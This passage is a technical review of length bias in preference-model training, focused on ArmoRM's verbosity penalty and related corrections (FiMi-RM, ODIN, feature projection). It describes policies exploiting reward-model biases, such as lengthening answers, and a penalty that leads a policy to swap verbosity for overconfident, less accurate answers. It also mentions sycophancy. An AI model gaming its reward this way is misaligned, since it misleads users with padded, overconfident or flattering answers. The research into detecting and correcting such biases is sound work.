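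Two papers allow a more informative comparison. Meng and colleagues generated answers, labeled them with ArmoRM and used them to train the Llama model and Google's Gemma-2-9B with DPO. Huang and colleagues relabeled those answers with FsfairX and trained the same two models with DPO. They repeated both runs after subtracting 0.001 points per character from FsfairX's scores. The answer lengths for Meng and colleagues' Gemma model come from its page on Ollama, a site that distributes open models.

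| Source of the labels | Llama: answer length | Llama: length-controlled win rate | Gemma: answer length | Gemma: length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 1,967 → 2,404 | 41.8% | 1,521 → 2,365 | 62.8% |
| FsfairX minus length penalty | 1,967 → 1,989 | 50.0% | 1,521 → 1,491 | 67.5% |
| ArmoRM | 1,920 → 2,000 | 48.2% | 1,571 → 2,016 | 67.8% |

The arrows here show the change from before training to after it. Training on FsfairX's labels made Llama's answers 22% longer, while training on ArmoRM's made them only 4% longer and produced a higher length-controlled win rate. Since the prompts, candidate answers and training method were the same, this is the best available evidence that ArmoRM encourages length less than the model it was built from.

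On Gemma, the improvement was only partial. FsfairX's labels lengthened the answers by 55% and ArmoRM's by 28%. The plain character penalty kept them at about their original length, with nearly the same win rate. A policy that learns from ArmoRM can still become much wordier, depending on the starting model.

The comparison has weaknesses. Two teams ran the training and evaluation separately, and the untrained Llama model's length-controlled win rate is 23.9% in one paper and 26.0% in the other. That gap is small compared with the differences in length, but it matters for the win rates. More importantly, ArmoRM differs from FsfairX in its objectives and gating as well as in the penalty, and any of these could have reduced the preference for length. The prompts also came from UltraFeedback, the dataset Wang and colleagues used to set the penalty coefficients, so the correction may do worse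 on other kinds of request.

*PIKA* (2025) offers a small check on different data. It reports AlpacaEval results for models trained on a synthetic dataset with either ArmoRM or Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2 is the model with which Li and colleagues saw answers double in length. The raw and length-controlled win rates were 30.1% and 29.9% with ArmoRM, and 30.3% and 31.0% with Skywork. If ArmoRM's correction had made the policy distinctly more concise, length control should have raised its win rate more than Skywork's. Instead, length control lowered ArmoRM's rate by 0.2 points and raised Skywork's by 0.7, although differences of about a point may be noise.

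Meng and colleagues used SimPO to train a Gemma model on ArmoRM's labels. Human voters in Chatbot Arena ranked it 25th in September 2024, while the original Gemma ranked 36th. The new model's AlpacaEval answers were 17% longer than the original's, so part of the gain may reflect the voters' preference for longer answers.

### Isolating the penalty

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training and classed ArmoRM's correction as "undetermined". Thirteen of the works received this label because their evidence is compatible with both success and several kinds of failure. Lamparth and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues relied on RewardBench accuracy alone, trained no policy and reported no penalty coefficients. None of the 30 works met the survey's standard for showing that a correction had succeeded,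 so ArmoRM is not unusual in falling short. The DPO results above add some evidence about policies, but they compare whole reward models, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect either.

The experiment that would do so needs fairly little compute. ArmoRM applies the penalty through a matrix that converts its raw scores into adjusted ones, and the example code in the model card shows how to read it. Researchers should therefore be able to recover from the public model the coefficients that the paper omits. They could switch the penalty off by replacing the matrix with one that leaves the scores unchanged. That alone would be an unfair test, because the gating layer learned its weights from adjusted scores. They would also need to train a second gating layer on the same preference pairs with the raw scores, but they could leave the 8-billion-parameter backbone unchanged.

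Both versions could then score the same answers. The comparison should first measure how strongly each version's final score rises with verbosity and with length among answers to the same prompt, since pooling the prompts can hide opposite trends. It should also report accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A good correction would raise accuracy where the shorter answer is better and lower it little, if at all, where the longer one is better. A large drop in accuracy where the longer answer is better would indicate overcorrection.

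Some newer benchmarks make this kind of split. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) test whether reward models prefer a concise correct answer to a verbose wrong one. They found that models that did this well also tended to produce policies whose AlpacaEval results held up better under length control. But an overall average can hide the problem. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the top reward model on RM-Bench averaged 70.1%, but scored 89.0% when style favored the right answer and 46.6% when style favored the wrong one.

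The remaining step is to optimize policies against both versions. Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, or a short run of reinforcement learning. They advise using at least two unrelated starting models, and the contrast between Llama and Gemma supports that advice. Besides length and correctness, they would track expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in case either increases as answers get shorter. They would also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a change in spread alters the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original policy. FsfairX with a plain character penalty would be a sensible third option to test, since on the existing figures that much simpler correction did about as well as ArmoRM.

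## What can go wrong when verbosity is subtracted from a reward?

Researchers have tested length corrections far more thoroughly on other reward models than on ArmoRM. The figures from those tests don't apply to ArmoRM, but it might fail in the same ways, because most of these corrections, like ArmoRM's, estimate how much length or verbosity adds to a score and subtract that amount.

### A straight line through a curve

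ArmoRM subtracts the same amount for every extra point of verbosity, which suits a reward that rises linearly with verbosity. But in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that an uncorrected reward model's scores rose with length at first, then flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens.

Suppose five equally good answers have 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens, and the reward model gives all but the shortest a bonus of 0.10. The best-fitting line of reward against length rises by 0.02 per 50 tokens, and subtracting it brings the correlation with length to zero. But the 100-token answer still scores 0.08 higher than the 50-token one, and the 250-token answer now scores 0.06 lower than the 100-token one, although both had the same reward before the correction.

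Zhao and colleagues' remedy, FiMi-RM, fits a curve instead of a line. According to the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, it raised AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and shortened answers in all seven settings Zhao and colleagues report, including best-of-N selection, DPO and GRPO.

ArmoRM may be less exposed to this problem because it subtracts a predicted verbosity rating rather than a token count. An annotator who has given a 300-word answer the top verbosity rating can't rate a 600-word answer any higher, so the rating flattens for long answers too. If helpfulness flattens at about the same point, a straight line could fit the relationship between them quite well. Plotting ArmoRM's raw objectives against its verbosity score would show whether the relationship is close to linear.

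### Prompts that call for long answers

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality during reward model training, so it needs no penalty afterwards. The model has two output heads. Training pushes one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to, and only the second, the quality head, is used to train the policy. The quality head's correlation with length fell to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy, and the resulting policies scored higher than ordinary ones at the same answer length.

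Discarding the length head, or fitting a better curve and subtracting it, treats length as irrelevant on every prompt. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer, discarding the length head more than doubled the reward model's error rate, as did balancing the lengths in the training data. Their method keeps ODIN's length head and adds its score back with a weight learned from the prompt, so length can still count where the request calls for it.

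Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO from a model whose answers averaged 198 tokens. GPT-4o compared each policy with one trained on the uncorrected reward, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues collect the results:

| Correction | Answer length, in tokens | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length restored by prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

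The win rates rise with answer length, so the judge's bias toward longer answers could explain some of the ranking, but not all of it, because the 228-token policy beat the 261-token one. The comparison is also a little unfair to ODIN, which compared policies at equal lengths, while Bu and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of training.

ArmoRM is partly protected from this problem because its verbosity rating takes the prompt into account and its gating layer can reduce the penalty. But it can't reward verbosity as Bu and colleagues' method can, so if the predicted rating doesn't reflect a prompt's need for a long answer, later steps in the model can't fully correct the error.

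### Zero overall, but not within a prompt

Best-of-N selection compares answers to a single prompt, and so does GRPO. ArmoRM's zero-correlation condition pools answers to many prompts, so it also picks up differences between prompts, which have no bearing on either. Here are two invented reward models scoring two answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Length, in tokens | Model A | Model B | Model B, corrected |
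|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Quick fact | 200 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Explanation | 300 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Explanation | 400 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Model A's scores have zero Pearson and Spearman correlation with length across the four answers. But the model scores the longer answer 0.20 higher on both prompts, so a policy trained on it would learn to write longer answers.

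Model B gives the shorter and longer answers the same score on each prompt. But explanations are longer and score higher, so its scores rise by 0.08 per 100 tokens when the two prompts are pooled. Subtracting that slope brings the pooled correlation between length and score to zero, but it also creates a bias against length, so the longer answer now scores 0.08 lower on both prompts.

The remedy is to subtract each prompt's averages from the scores and the lengths before estimating the slope. Model A then gets a penalty of 0.20 per 100 tokens and Model B gets none. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of centered correction. Centering matters most for Bradley-Terry models. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change their predicted preferences, so training leaves the level of each prompt's scores arbitrary. ArmoRM's objectives predict absolute ratings, so their levels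 are more meaningful. Its verbosity rating is relative to the request, so it should also vary less from prompt to prompt than raw length does.

A correction published by Huang and colleagues shows the gap between pooled and within-prompt results. They plot a trained model's rewards against answer length and fit a smooth curve, whose height at each length depends mainly on answers of similar length. They then subtract that height from each answer's reward. The curve can fit the flattening that a straight line can't, and correcting 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor. The method assumes that, on average, true quality in the data does not depend on length.

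In the paper's own tests, the curve raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.93 for a simpler version that subtracts a local average and 2.18 for a fixed penalty per character. No model lost much more than a point with the curve. Using the calibrated rewards to label data for DPO raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama models and 7 for Gemma models.

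Lamparth and colleagues tested the same calibration on five reward models using best-of-64 selection. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, before and after calibration. They fitted the curve on one set of AlpacaEval prompts and tested it on 512 others. They did the same with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Reward model | Within-prompt length correlation, AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate against uncorrected picks | GSM8K accuracy |
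|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, averaging over the models and ignoring signs. The within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three models it changed from positive to negative. On GSM8K, the calibration instead shifted scores toward longer solutions, and all five models ended up favoring them. Perhaps harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores, so the pooled curve slopes downward and subtracting it raises the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones.

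The practical damage was mostly small, since the win rates all lie within two points of 50%. These results also don't cancel the favorable ones. Any shift towards short answers tends to raise RewardBench scores, so a gain there could come from overshooting, but that doesn't explain the DPO results. The strength of the original bias may better explain why the results differ. In the best-of-64 test, the calibration brought the bias of DeBERTa, the most biased of the five models, closer to zero and pushed that of three others further away. One of the reward models in the DPO tests was FsfairX, ArmoRM's length-sensitive backbone. ArmoRM may therefore resemble the favorable cases more.

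### Correcting too far

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same five reward models for overcorrection. They took correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had a language model expand each correct solution, to an average of 477 words. They then used each reward model to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The last column shows the results with their own correction applied.

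| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, but it picks the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often reject a correct solution because it is wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Some rewrites may also contain new mistakes, but the recovery in the last column suggests that wordiness was the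 main cause for three of the four models.

Their correction works inside the network. They average the reward model's internal features over the wordy solutions and over the concise ones, and take the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. Removing that direction from an answer's features h gives

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · h, the corrected reward is

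w · h′ = w · h − (w · p)(p · h)

This correction closely resembles ArmoRM's rᵢ − λᵢV, since V is also a weighted sum of features. The projection p · h corresponds to the verbosity score V, and w · p corresponds to the penalty coefficient λᵢ. However, w · p comes from the reward model's own weights, while λᵢ comes from a pooled correlation. If the reward model already penalizes verbosity, w · p is negative and the correction raises the scores of verbose responses. Because p comes from long and short solutions to the same problems, differences between prompts don't distort it.

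On RewardBench 2, the scores from AllenAI's model had a pooled Spearman correlation of 0.37 with length, but the model gave wordy solutions much lower scores on GSM8K. A verbosity coefficient fitted to the pooled correlation would have lowered the scores of those solutions even further.

The best-of-64 experiment also tested this correction. It reduced the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval to 0.035 and won more than half the comparisons for four of the five models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI's. Fein and colleagues report the same experiment as Lamparth and colleagues, and both Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this is one result. For the AlpacaEval test, they built the direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt, which gave their method an advantage on a within-prompt measure. The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from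 70.1% to 69.3%.

### When another flaw takes over

A correction can also reduce verbosity as intended but cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using Skywork's Llama-8B reward model and subtracting a fixed number of points from the reward per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each penalty strength and averaged the results.

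| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Free-form accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and TriviaQA consists of trivia questions without answer options. Calibration error measures the gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy. Under the heavier penalty, the policy gave shorter answers and got far more trivia questions wrong, though its stated confidence rose slightly. These changes did not occur without the penalty, so ordinary training did not cause them.

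Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where a correction suppresses one bias and the policy then raises its score in another way. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging adds words, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" made this Skywork model 27 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong one.

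The experiment is better evidence of the harm than of this explanation, which is plausible but unproven. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, so most of the extra calibration error comes from the fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher drove the change, and they used one dataset, one reward model and one starting policy. The four heavily penalized policies also varied a good deal, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52.

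A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, the policies did not become significantly more likely to change their answers when a user objected.

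ArmoRM's penalty could lower the scores of answers with justified caveats if its verbosity objective treats caveats as padding. Its separate scores for honesty and truthfulness might offset this, but ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from those too. Comparing its scores for the same answer with and without a justified caveat would help show whether it penalizes such caveats.

### Why fixed test answers cannot settle it

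Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof uses an invented reward:

reward = length + confidence + quality

Only quality should count, and the correction removes length. In the test answers the three traits are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. Its effect in training depends on how the traits go together in the policy's own answers. Once length stops earning reward, traits that usually accompany it lose support too. If each trait has a standard deviation of 1, then

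change in a trait = −(its correlation with length) / β

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Four starting policies then give four outcomes:

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Success with a side effect |
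| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any benchmark score must also be the same. Substitution here includes a shift in another flaw in either direction, so the fall in confidence in the third row counts. If longer answers hedged more, the correlation between length and confidence would be negative, and confidence would rise.

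The theorem shows that a test set can mislead, but not that it usually does. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 with results under PPO. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a useful guide, but these correlations are too weak for it to confirm that a particular correction works.

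A second theorem shows that optimizing policies against both versions of the reward is enough, provided that researchers compare the resulting policies on true quality and every other flaw of concern. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the guarantee covers only the flaws that researchers measure. True quality is also hard to measure on open-ended questions, where researchers may have to rely on another judge with its own biases.

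If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with only part of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If a partial correction improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is removing something that made the answers better. Applying a partial correction to ArmoRM would mean multiplying all the penalty coefficients by the same fraction and retraining the small gating layer each time.
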